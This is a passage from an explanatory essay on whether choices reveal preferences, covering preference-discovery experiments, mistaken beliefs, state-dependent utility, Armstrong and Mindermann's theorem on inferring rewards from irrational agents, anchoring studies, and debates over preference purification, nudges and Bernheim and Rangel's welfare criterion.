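Exploration had also nearly stopped by the end, as 75% of the people with 20 rounds tried nothing new in the last five. The researchers take this as a sign that some goods would never be tried, but people have little reason to explore with two rounds left, so the approaching end may partly explain it. Participants' choices were also not perfectly consistent. In 21% of all choices, people picked a food they had tried when another they had tried was worth more, though the difference was usually small. These mistakes caused some of the lost points, although people whose final choices followed their beliefs exactly did no better than the rest.

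The researchers assigned values because real tastes differ between people, change as people get full and are hard to observe. Assigning values also gave them a correct ranking to compare with the choices, which economists studying real preferences never have. But because the researchers supplied the tastes, the experiment can't show that people have underlying tastes to discover. It also can't show that people recognise their tastes from experience, because the software showed them an item's value after one purchase. A person who eats a real quince has to judge for herself how much she enjoyed it, and may have been in a bad mood or picked an unripe one. The experiment is good evidence that people who could discover their preferences would often stop before they had done so.

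### What the order of choices adds

An observer could guard against this problem by recording what a person has tried. Ferreira and Gravel base their tests on such a record. One of their examples shows how much the order of choices matters, and it has the same form as Ben's choices in the canteen, which no single ranking fits. Here are Ben's four choices in two different orders.

| Day | One order | Another order |
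|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soup from all three dishes | Soup over pasta |
| 2 | Salad over soup | Salad over pasta |
| 3 | Soup over pasta | Soup from all three dishes |
| 4 | Salad over pasta | Salad over soup |

If Ben has never eaten any of the dishes before, the order on the left fits preference discovery. He tries soup, then salad, and never contradicts himself about dishes he knows. In the order on the right, he has tried both soup and salad by the end of the second day. He then picks soup when both are available, and the next day picks salad over soup. The standard test doesn't use dates, so it gives the same result for both columns.

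But Ben passes rather easily in the left-hand column, because he never has to choose between soup and salad after trying both, so the test has no chance to detect an inconsistency. He also never tastes the pasta in either column. An observer can use a record like this to see which comparisons to discount, but not to fill in the missing ones.

Ferreira and Gravel's stricter tests use some of the information in choices involving untried options. One test assumes that a person starts with a ranking based on her expectations, and moves an option up or down only when she first tries it. Suppose that over four days she picks soup over salad twice, then salad over pasta, then pasta over soup. By the third day, her choices rank the soup she has tried above untried salad, and untried salad above untried pasta. She should therefore prefer the soup to untried pasta, but on the fourth day she picks the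 pasta. Under this test's assumption, Dora's choice of bread over quinces reveals her expectation of quinces rather than her taste for them.

The person who tried the pasta may have been curious. To allow for this, Ferreira and Gravel also model people who know what future menus will contain. Curiosity makes an untried dish more attractive if it will be available again, because the person can use what she learns. Fear of getting hooked has the opposite effect. Someone may refuse to try vaping because she could always do it again. An observer who ignores future menus could mistake curiosity for liking the dish, or fear of getting hooked for disliking vaping.

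Ferreira and Gravel point out that any sequence of choices would pass these tests if the required number of tries were high enough. A shop's records also don't include what a customer ate at a friend's house, so the tests work best in experiments with goods that are new to all the participants.

### Mistaken beliefs

Even someone who knows her own tastes perfectly can choose the thing she likes less if she is wrong about her options. In a passage Decancq quotes in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the example of Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead in her tomb and takes poison. Juliet is alive, so his real options are to die or to elope with her. If a choice were enough to reveal a preference, we would have to conclude that Romeo preferred death to life with Juliet, when he actually chose death because he believed she was dead.

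Decancq, an economist, accepts the point but doubts how much it matters in practice, because economists mostly study situations in which beliefs stay fixed. But this reply works only if those beliefs are also correct. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2023) repeats an example of Guala's in which Vincent goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but goes to Bella Napoli because he wrongly believes that Vesuvio is closed. If Tony thinks it has closed for good, he may eat at Bella Napoli every Friday for years. His belief never changes and his choices are consistent, but an observer who inferred his preference from them would get it backwards.

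Practice corrects some false beliefs but helps others persist. Beck discusses a woman named Sam who eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Acting on her belief exposes the mistake, so she will not do it again. Tony's belief, by contrast, keeps him away from the one street where he could discover that he is wrong. He is stuck for much the same reason as Dora with her quinces, although he knows exactly how much he likes each pizza.

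Thoma, who defends the behavioural reading of preference, replies that economists should describe the options as the person sees them. On that description, Tony chose Bella Napoli from options that didn't include Vesuvio, so his choice doesn't show which restaurant he prefers. Hausman answers that Tony and Vincent have then made different choices even though they behaved the same way, so an observer can't tell what either of them chose without knowing what they believe. The observer can't learn that from behaviour without assuming something about what they want. Even if Tony says that Vesuvio is closed, this is evidence of his belief only if he wants to tell the truth.

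Thoma's repair prevents the false conclusion about Tony, but it requires knowing what people believe. Economists can often learn this easily by asking them, though they are then relying on more than choices.

### Probabilities and utilities that fit the same choices

When options are uncertain, beliefs come in degrees. Savage's method measures them by comparing bets on rain with bets on balls drawn from a bag of 100. It assumes that money is worth as much to Dora on a wet day as on a dry one. Without that assumption, her choices fit many different pairs of beliefs and utilities.

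Suppose Dora ranks all bets on the weather by

0.3 × u(prize if it rains) + 0.7 × u(prize if it stays dry).

The obvious reading is that she thinks rain has a 30% chance. But perhaps she thinks it has a 50% chance and cares less about money when it rains, because she can't go out and spend it. Say that rain multiplies the utility of any prize by 0.6 and dry weather multiplies it by 1.4. She then ranks bets by

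0.5 × 0.6 × u(prize if it rains) + 0.5 × 1.4 × u(prize if it stays dry).

Since 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, this is the same formula. Any probability of rain between 0 and 1 gives the same result if we choose multipliers that keep these products at 0.3 and 0.7.

| Probability of rain | Multiplier if it rains | Multiplier if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
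| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

Dora's utilities, as before, are u(£0) = 0, u(£40) = 0.6 and u(£100) = 1. On every row, a bet that pays £100 if it rains has an expected utility of 0.3, and a bet that pays £40 if it stays dry has 0.42. She therefore chooses the bet on dry weather whichever row is true. Bets on the bag of balls don't distinguish the rows either. A £100 bet on 30 balls wins equally often in wet and dry weather, so its expected utility on the second row is 0.3 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.4) = 0.3, the same as for the bet on rain.

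Dora satisfies Savage's axioms on every row because all the rows imply the same choices. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only if we assume that a prize has the same utility whatever happens. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler give axioms for preferences whose utilities depend on events, and under these axioms the probabilities are not unique. They then offer a reason to select one set of probabilities, but it comes from economic theory rather than from the choices alone.

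Both rows predict the same bets from Dora now, but they can predict different bets once she gets new information. Suppose a forecast that she trusts puts the chance of rain at 30%. If the first row was right, her bets don't change. If the second was right, she now gives rain a weight of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and dry weather a weight of 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98. She should then be indifferent between the bet on rain and a bet on only about 16 balls, because 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.98) ≈ 0.16. An observer could therefore tell which row was right, provided that she believes the forecast and it doesn't alter how much she cares about money in the rain. This replaces one assumption with two others, though they may be easier to accept.

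The same ambiguity affects anyone who wants to accuse a person of a mistake. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, imagine two people who choose between bets on a fair coin. Giles always gives heads and tails equal weight. Fiona does too, until she sees six heads in a row. Then she ranks bets by

0.45 × √(prize if heads) + 0.55 × √(prize if tails),

and after six tails she reverses the weights. Köszegi and Rabin conclude that Fiona believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads. But 0.45 is 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.55 is 0.5 × 1.1, so her choices also fit a woman who knows the coin is fair and enjoys money 10% more than usual when a run ends.

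Köszegi and Rabin would call this second theory wacky, and it does seem implausible. They assume that how much people like money does not depend on how a coin lands. Under that assumption, Fiona's bets reveal her mistaken belief about the coin, and knowing that belief helps an observer infer her other preferences. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. Since she thinks tails is more likely, she must like blueberries more. An observer who allowed her tastes to depend on the coin could not tell which berry she prefers.

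### Any preference fits with some way of choosing

So far the observer has known that Dora chooses what she thinks is best. If he doesn't know how she chooses, the ambiguity becomes much worse. The most general statement of this problem comes from computer science, where researchers try to infer people's goals from their behaviour so that machines can pursue them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much Dora wants it. A planner, which includes all her biases and mistakes, turns those wants into behaviour. A reward R and a planner p are compatible with her behaviour if p, applied to R, produces exactly what she does.

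Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour in question. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more choices won't help.

Ana's choices in the canteen, which always favour soup over salad and salad over pasta, are compatible with all of these pairs.

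| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Soup most, pasta least | Always takes what she wants most |
| Pasta most, soup least | Always takes what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed list of instructions |
| To do exactly what she does | Always takes what she wants most |

Rubinstein and Salant's man with the faulty operating system is an example of the second row. Armstrong and Mindermann generalise it. For any planner p, there is an opposite planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative. Giving the opposite planner the opposite reward therefore produces the same behaviour, even if p is imperfect. If Ana's choices fit a forgetful woman who likes soup and tries to get what she likes, they fit equally well a forgetful woman who likes pasta and tries to avoid what she likes.

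The last row works even for people whose choices fit no ranking. Ben counts as a perfect maximiser if we say he wants salad when only soup and salad are available, and soup when there is pasta too. Hausman's warning about redescribing the options applies here in another form, because anybody's choices can count as rational if the reward depends on the whole situation.

Ana's behaviour is compatible with every reward, so anyone who chooses on her behalf risks serving her badly. In this literature, regret is how much worse she does than she could have done. Whatever the helper does, her regret is at least half of the worst possible under some compatible reward.

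### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simpler explanation does not single out the right pair. Scientists often use this principle to choose between theories that fit the data equally well. Here it seems to rule out the strange rows, which most people would reject as far-fetched, because a woman who likes soup and takes it sounds simpler than a woman who likes pasta and always avoids it.

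They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest description of everything Ana would ever do is 1,000 characters long. No compatible pair can have a much shorter description, because applying its planner to its reward gives her behaviour, and that takes only a few extra instructions. The pair in which she wants nothing and follows a list needs only the 1,000 characters and a few more instructions, so it is close to the simplest possible pair.

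The true pair is probably longer, because it has to include both her behaviour and how far each action falls short of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify how strongly anchoring affects her, and why it affects her more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what counts as rational, and cite Slovic and Tversky's experiment on the Allais problems as evidence. If two sensible people can look at the same choices and disagree about which are mistakes, the behaviour alone does not settle the question, and a description has to add that information.

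This part of the argument is a conjecture, as they acknowledge. Nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable pair, so nobody can prove how long its description must be. The length also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair takes a single character. But the argument about opposites does not depend on the conjecture. Turning any pair into its opposite takes two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the length of the description in any ordinary language. So even if simplicity ruled out the list of instructions, it would barely distinguish the woman who likes soup from the woman who likes pasta.

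### Adding assumptions about error

People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that preferences are unknowable. Since behaviour and simplicity are not enough to identify preferences, people must also share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The useful replies to their theorem accept it and propose such assumptions.

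A common assumption in computer science is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better options are more likely but not certain. If Ana chooses soup over pasta nine times in ten, this assumption implies that soup is worth about 2.2 units more to her, because the odds are 9 to 1 and e²·² ≈ 9. It also rules out the possibility that Ana prefers pasta but usually chooses soup, since a noisily rational person chooses the option she prefers more often.

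The assumption that people are noisily rational, choosing what they prefer at least half the time, fails when they make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose Dora buys a doughnut on her way home 30 days in a row, although she would rather give them up. If a noisily rational person preferred to go without, the chance of her buying 30 in a row would be at most about one in a billion. An observer who made this assumption would therefore conclude with great confidence that Dora prefers to buy the doughnuts.

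Armstrong and Mindermann describe work from 2015 by Owain Evans and colleagues that estimates a person's preferences together with specific errors, such as planning only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Suppose Dora plans her route in the morning and chooses a longer one that avoids the bakery. An observer who allows for temptation can explain both the detour and the doughnuts by supposing that she wants to give doughnuts up but gives in when she can smell them. But the same behaviour would fit a woman who loves doughnuts and forgets in the morning how good they are. To prefer the first explanation, the observer has to assume that Dora thinks more clearly when she plans her route than when she is outside the bakery.

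Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge that they need assumptions of this kind. They say that a good theory of mistakes will often specify circumstances in which people don't make them, because those are the best places to observe what people want. They also argue that economists who treat everyone as rational need such assumptions. A person might, for example, enjoy a painful death if it were forced on her, but prefer cake whenever she has a choice. She is rational, but no choice could reveal that she would like the death, because if she chose it, it would no longer be forced on her. Economists rule out this case by assuming that people like the same things whether or not they choose them, which is sensible but not derived from observed choices.

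Another strategy is to start with something people almost certainly want. If we assume that Dora prefers more money to less, we can watch her choose between sums of money, see how she goes wrong, and use what we learn about her planner to interpret choices where we don't know what she wants. A 2019 method that Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try works partly like this. It starts with a noisily rational planner and uses examples to adjust it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational person.

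This gets around the theorem only if Dora makes the same kinds of mistake in money games as in shopping. Discouragingly, Chen and colleagues found no link between shoppers' consistency in the laboratory and in the supermarket. Their measures were noisy, and consistency is only one feature of a planner, but an observer would still be taking a risk if he used Dora's habits in money games to interpret her shopping.

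### Practice as an assumption

The discovered preference hypothesis also specifies when people don't make mistakes, namely when they have had enough practice, incentive and feedback. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it assumes that Dora's reward stays the same from round to round while her planner improves, until her choices maximise the reward. Her behaviour over time does not show that this assumption is true, even if it converges perfectly.

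Suppose Dora asks £8 for a lottery in the first round of an auction and £5 in the sixth, and then stays at £5. Her asking price is the lottery's value to her plus any error she makes. At least three different histories could explain why her price fell and then stayed the same.

| History | Value and error in round 1 | Value and error in round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| She discovers her preference | £5, with an error of +£3 | £5, with no error |
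| Her preference changes | £8, with no error | £5, with no error |
| She drifts into a mistake | £8, with no error | £8, with an error of −£3 |

An economist who trusts the practised choice is assuming the history in the top row. He may have good reasons for this assumption, but they must rest on something other than the figures £8 and £5. Evidence that other people's asks also settle down would not help justify it, because all three histories end with a steady ask.

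Experiments with assigned values can help, because the experimenter knows the right answer. *Preference Discovery* cites a 2004 experiment by Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux in which people who repeated a choice could converge to the value the experimenters had given them. This is direct evidence that practice can remove errors, and it makes the top row more plausible for Dora. But someone who knows that the experimenter will pay her £5 for a token only has to learn how to trade it. The evidence therefore applies to Dora if she overstates her price because she misunderstands the auction, but not if she is unsure how much she likes the lottery, because the people with tokens were told what the tokens were worth.

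Practice does not always reduce errors. In Isoni and colleagues' experiment, misleadingly high prices led people to ask more for a low-value lottery, and the effect grew from the first round to the last. An economist who trusted the last round would have to conclude that people in those markets valued the same lottery almost 50% more than people in the control markets did.

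## Whether inconsistent choices hide a true preference

Practice, feedback and reconsideration remove some inconsistencies but not others. When someone's choices still depend on how an experimenter presents the options, an observer has to decide whether the choice made under any of the presentations reflects that person's true preference.

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a problem that makes it very hard to decide whether inconsistent choices hide a true preference. A disease will kill 600 people if nothing is done, and the government must choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there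 was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first.

Both versions describe the same programmes, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. If the groups were alike, at least half of these respondents would choose the certain result in one version and the gamble in the other. No ranking of the two programmes allows this, whether or not it satisfies independence. Feedback would not help much, since no one could learn from the number of survivors which description she should have gone by.

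Choices are context-dependent when they vary like this with features that seem irrelevant. Whether a person has a true preference that only some of her choices express is a separate question from whether satisfying that preference would be good for her. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The child really wants the chocolate and would enjoy it, but the parent may still be right that less is better. Conversely, an adult may have no settled preference between cake and fruit, even though the fruit would be better for her.

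### Orderly answers from arbitrary starting points

Slovic and Lichtenstein were among the psychologists who came to think that people often construct their preferences while choosing. Hausman now accepts this, within limits. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), he imagines a long-standing vegetarian named Maryanne, who is unlikely to order a steak whatever the menu looks like. But at a Chinese restaurant with unfamiliar vegetarian dishes, she may make up a ranking as she reads the menu, and might have made up a different one if the menu had used another font.

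Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found that people's choices can look very orderly even if they make up their preferences as they go along. The researchers showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that they might have to buy one. Here are the average answers for four of the products, with the students in five groups from the lowest digits to the highest.

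| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Ordinary wine | Better wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest digits would pay more than three times as much for the keyboard as those with the lowest. Yet students in every row would pay more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. Over 95% of the students individually agreed with these comparisons.

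Ariely and his co-authors suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A student whose number ends in 25 might find anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the ordinary wine and anything from $10 to $50 reasonable for the better one. Both ranges include $25, so she could say yes or no to either wine at that price. But if she happens to say yes to the ordinary wine, she has to value the better one at more than $25, and her later answers follow from her first. Someone who remembered all her choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, even if her first choice was arbitrary. Her consistency would come from remembering her earlier choices, but an observer who saw only the later ones could easily mistake it for an underlying preference.

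The students may have been unsure what keyboards cost in the shops. The researchers therefore used an annoying noise, which has no market price, and let people hear it before they valued it. They asked some of the 132 participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then stated the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds. The order of the noises also mattered. In a version with longer noises, people wanted $5.56 for 300 seconds if they had just priced 100 seconds, but $3.65 if they had just priced 600.

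These people did have some preferences. When they ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk was off, their social security numbers did not affect the ranking. They seem to have known roughly how unpleasant the noise was, but not how many dollars would make up for it. The same difficulty arose without money in another experiment, where people chose between the noise and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162. People can therefore have a definite view about which of two things is worse without having a fixed rate at which they would exchange one for the other.

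The size of these effects is uncertain. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Average asking prices were 19.6 cents after the low number and 25.2 cents after the high one. This 29% difference is about half the size of the original and could easily be due to chance. In a blog post, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) objected that nearly half of the Bologna valuations were 10 cents or less, which left the low number little room to push them down. They argue that we cannot tell from the replication whether there is a sizeable effect or none. They also report two successful repetitions of the experiment with social security numbers, one by another team using real decisions.

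Maniadis and colleagues themselves warn against drawing conclusions from one small experiment, and nobody can compare the two data sets directly because the original data are lost. But after this dispute, the finding that matters most to the discovered preference hypothesis has the weakest support. The evidence that experience does not remove the effect of an arbitrary starting point comes from the noise experiments, while the successful repetitions used ordinary products and did not give people repeated experience of them.

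### Joe in the cafeteria

Many behavioural economists respond to context-dependence by trying to work out what a person would have chosen without her errors, an approach Hausman calls "preference purification". The lawyer Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler describe these errors as failures of attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control. They recommend "nudges", which steer people by changing how options appear without removing any. A cafeteria director, for example, could put the fruit in front of the cake.

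Infante and colleagues object that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how the agent inside reasons, or why its reasoning should produce a complete and consistent ranking. In their main argument, a customer named Joe takes either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. The cafeteria director wants to satisfy Joe's true preference, so she needs to know what he would choose if he reasoned perfectly.

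Infante and colleagues imagine a man, SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. To decide, he has to weigh health against enjoyment, and no one has shown that there is a formula for doing so. His reasoning may therefore leave open which dessert is better, all things considered. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he has to take something. If he follows that feeling, his choice depends on the display, but he makes no mistake in reasoning, because he does not believe that being at the front makes a dessert more valuable.

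A defender could answer that a truly rational person must have a complete ranking. SuperReasoner could meet this demand by making up a preference wherever his reasons run out. But the director wanted to know what Joe prefers, and a preference that an imaginary person invents to satisfy a rule is hardly one Joe has had all along.

The argument shows that we cannot infer that at least one of Joe's choices is a mistake just because they vary with the display. Anyone who wants to correct him needs separate evidence of an error, though he may still have a true preference between cake and fruit. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification without an inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together and not how she arrived at them. This avoids the odd psychology of an inner agent, but coherence does not determine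 whether Joe should settle on the cake or the fruit, just as it did not determine which of her conflicting answers Dora should change.

Infante and colleagues make a similar point about the Allais problems. Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues have proposed a method for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor estimates how the patient weights probabilities, then replaces those weights with the actual probabilities, as expected utility theory requires. This treats the weights as mistakes about how likely the outcomes are. But if we told the patient that an outcome had a 1% chance and then asked how likely it was, he would surely say 1%.

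The doctor still has to decide, and Infante and colleagues allow her to use the method as long as she does not claim to have found the patient's hidden preferences. They compare her to an economist whose model gives every job seeker one home address, when some real people have two and others have none. The economist has to pick an address to make the model work. Similarly, someone managing Dora's savings might use 0.54, the average of her two utilities for £40, 0.6 and 0.48. That could be a sensible compromise even if Dora has never had a utility of 0.54 for £40.

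### Which Joe to believe

Hausman first replied in 2016 that we can learn what Joe prefers without imagining anyone inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. Hausman also suggested that experimenters could measure preferences in settings that present the options without bias.

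In their rejoinder, *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues answer that nobody knows which settings are unbiased. For example, choosing between two bets and pricing each bet both look unbiased, yet the two methods lead to preference reversals. As for regret, Joe can feel it whether or not he eats the cake. He regrets eating it when he is standing in front of the mirror and isn't hungry, but he would also have regretted reaching the counter with too little money to buy it. He thinks health, small pleasures and spontaneity all matter, and the balance he strikes between them depends on what he is attending to. We need some reason to trust his judgment in front of the mirror more than his judgment at the counter.

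Hausman's argument would be stronger if Joe regretted the cake wherever he was and hardly ever regretted the fruit. Most of us would then conclude that he wants to eat less cake. But Infante and colleagues describe Joe's regrets as more evenly balanced, and research would be needed to find out how many people are like him.

Kahneman proposed letting Joe decide which context to trust. In 1979 he and Tversky wrote that people normally correct their anomalies once they notice them, but by 1996 he was criticising Plott for assuming much the same thing. In February 2015 Sugden sent Kahneman the critique of preference purification, expecting him to agree, but he did not.

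Kahneman wrote back that people often feel some choices come closer to their "true self" than others. Most would say these are the choices they make when they are calm, have time to reflect and see the problem broadly. He described an informal study about a theatregoer who has lost either her ticket or its price in cash, and must decide whether to buy a ticket. People who heard about the lost ticket first often said they would not buy another, but then said they would buy one after losing cash. People who heard about the cash first said they would buy a ticket, and gave the same answer for the lost ticket. If people had only wanted to repeat their first answer, both groups would have done so. Kahneman inferred that people see the answer about cash as closer to what they really want.

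People reacted differently to the disease problem. When Kahneman and Tversky showed them their own conflicting choices, again informally, they were "dumbfounded" and had no strong feeling that either version was the better guide. Kahneman thought this was because their moral emotions attach to changes, such as saving or losing lives, and not to the final number of people alive, which is the same in both versions. He concluded that people have no true preference about some problems.

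Sugden replied that if Joe's view of cake depends on the context, his view of his true self may depend on it too. We could test this by asking Joe, once at the mirror and once at the counter, which setting he trusts. He has a true preference in Kahneman's sense if he names the mirror both times, but not if he trusts whichever setting he is in.

By the end of the exchange, Kahneman and Sugden agreed on more than they had expected. Kahneman said that true preferences are "certainly not rational in the classic sense", and Sugden takes him to have withdrawn the 1979 remark. They still disagreed about how often people have a stable view of which context to trust. That is largely an empirical question, and Kahneman's evidence was informal.

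### What is good for Joe

Hausman had changed his mind by 2022, when he wrote that Infante and colleagues were right that Sunstein and Thaler's position needs an inner rational agent. Mistakes from false beliefs, like Romeo's, are still easy to identify. But Hausman's friend Mary, who is nearly diabetic, took a second helping of chocolate mousse knowing exactly what was in it, and regretted it the next morning. She may be a careful person who slipped, or an epicure still influenced by a strict upbringing. Hausman no longer thinks that policymakers can or need to determine which she is.

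He proposes judging such choices by general rules about what is good for people. Two helpings of mousse are bad for most people in Mary's position, so her choice was probably bad for her, whatever her true preference was, if she had one. A cafeteria director can put fruit at the front because it is healthier, health is good for people, and those who want cake can still reach it.

This gives up on Sunstein and Thaler's promise to make people better off "as judged by themselves", but that promise may not mean much if people construct their preferences. Suppose an employer enrols Nancy in a pension plan unless she opts out. She stays in and thinks she is better off. If she had needed to opt in, she might have stayed out and been just as satisfied. In that case, she would judge herself better off with whichever option the employer made the default.

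Although Hausman has long held that satisfying a preference is not the same as being well off, he thinks preferences are usually good evidence of well-being, because people tend to choose what they reasonably believe is good for them. But Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* that if people don't reliably know what they like, we cannot assume that voluntary trades leave them better off.

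General rules work best where hardly anyone disputes the benefit. Hausman admits that relying on them avoids the hard questions about what well-being consists of, and that no policymaker can know whether Nancy in particular should be saving more. General rules also help little with the disease problem. Everyone agrees that saving lives is good, but no familiar rule settles whether to save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600.

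### Ranking only where choices agree

In *Beyond revealed preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel try to keep choice as the standard without looking for a true preference behind it. Roughly, they rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available in any context, regardless of how the options are displayed or what time it is.

In a 1998 field experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for the following week. Workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than after lunch. Suppose Joe is one of them, and these are his choices.

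| Menu | Choosing after lunch | Choosing in the late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, chocolate | Apple | Chocolate |
| Apple, crackers | Apple | Apple |
| Chocolate, crackers | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Apple, chocolate, crackers | Apple | Chocolate |

Joe never takes the crackers when he could have an apple or chocolate, so both rank above crackers. But his choice between the apple and the chocolate varies, so neither ranks above the other. Someone ordering snacks for Joe can rule out the crackers but has no basis for choosing between the other two.

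The ranking can have gaps, but under weak assumptions it cannot contain a cycle. Suppose it put soup above salad, salad above pasta and pasta above soup for Carla. She could then never choose anything from a menu with all three dishes, because each would have another ranked above it. In fact she takes soup from the full menu, but pasta when soup is the only alternative. Soup and pasta are therefore unranked against each other, while soup still ranks above salad and salad above pasta. So the method can rank some options even when no ordinary ranking fits the choices.

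Bernheim and Rangel show that no other criterion can rank more options than theirs without sometimes overruling a person's choices. But if moving the fruit to the front makes Joe switch from cake to fruit, then he has chosen each while the other was available, so their criterion can't rank either above the other. The same is true of every nudge that works only by changing the presentation. The cafeteria director can therefore never use the criterion to show that her nudge has made Joe better off.

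Large gaps also appear when economists value goods. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, the median value of a coffee mug was $3.12 for students who chose between a mug and money, and $7.12 for students who already had the mug and could sell it. If one person gave both answers, the mug would rank above $3 and below $8, but the criterion could not compare it with $5. A cost–benefit analyst could not use it to decide whether to spend $5 on giving her a mug. More evidence can only widen the gaps. For example, if Joe grabs the crackers once because he is in a hurry, the apple no longer ranks above them.

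Bernheim and Rangel fill some of the gaps by allowing an observer to set aside "suspect" choices, made in conditions that impair a person's ability to take in information, think it through or act on a decision. If Joe's afternoon choices are set aside, the apple ranks above the chocolate. But somebody has to decide whether hunger impairs his judgement or makes him remember how good chocolate tastes, which is the same dispute as the one about the mirror and the counter. In the disease problem, neither description obviously impairs anyone's thinking. If a health official's choices changed with the wording, as most people's seem to, the two programmes would remain unranked for her even though she had to pick one.

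Even when the criterion ranks one option above another, it does not show that the higher one is better for the person. Bernheim explains that he and Rangel define welfare directly in terms of choice, not well-being or the person's underlying objectives. Dora always chooses bread over quinces, which she has never tried but would enjoy more. The criterion therefore ranks bread above quinces, and anyone who used it to shop for her would keep buying bread.
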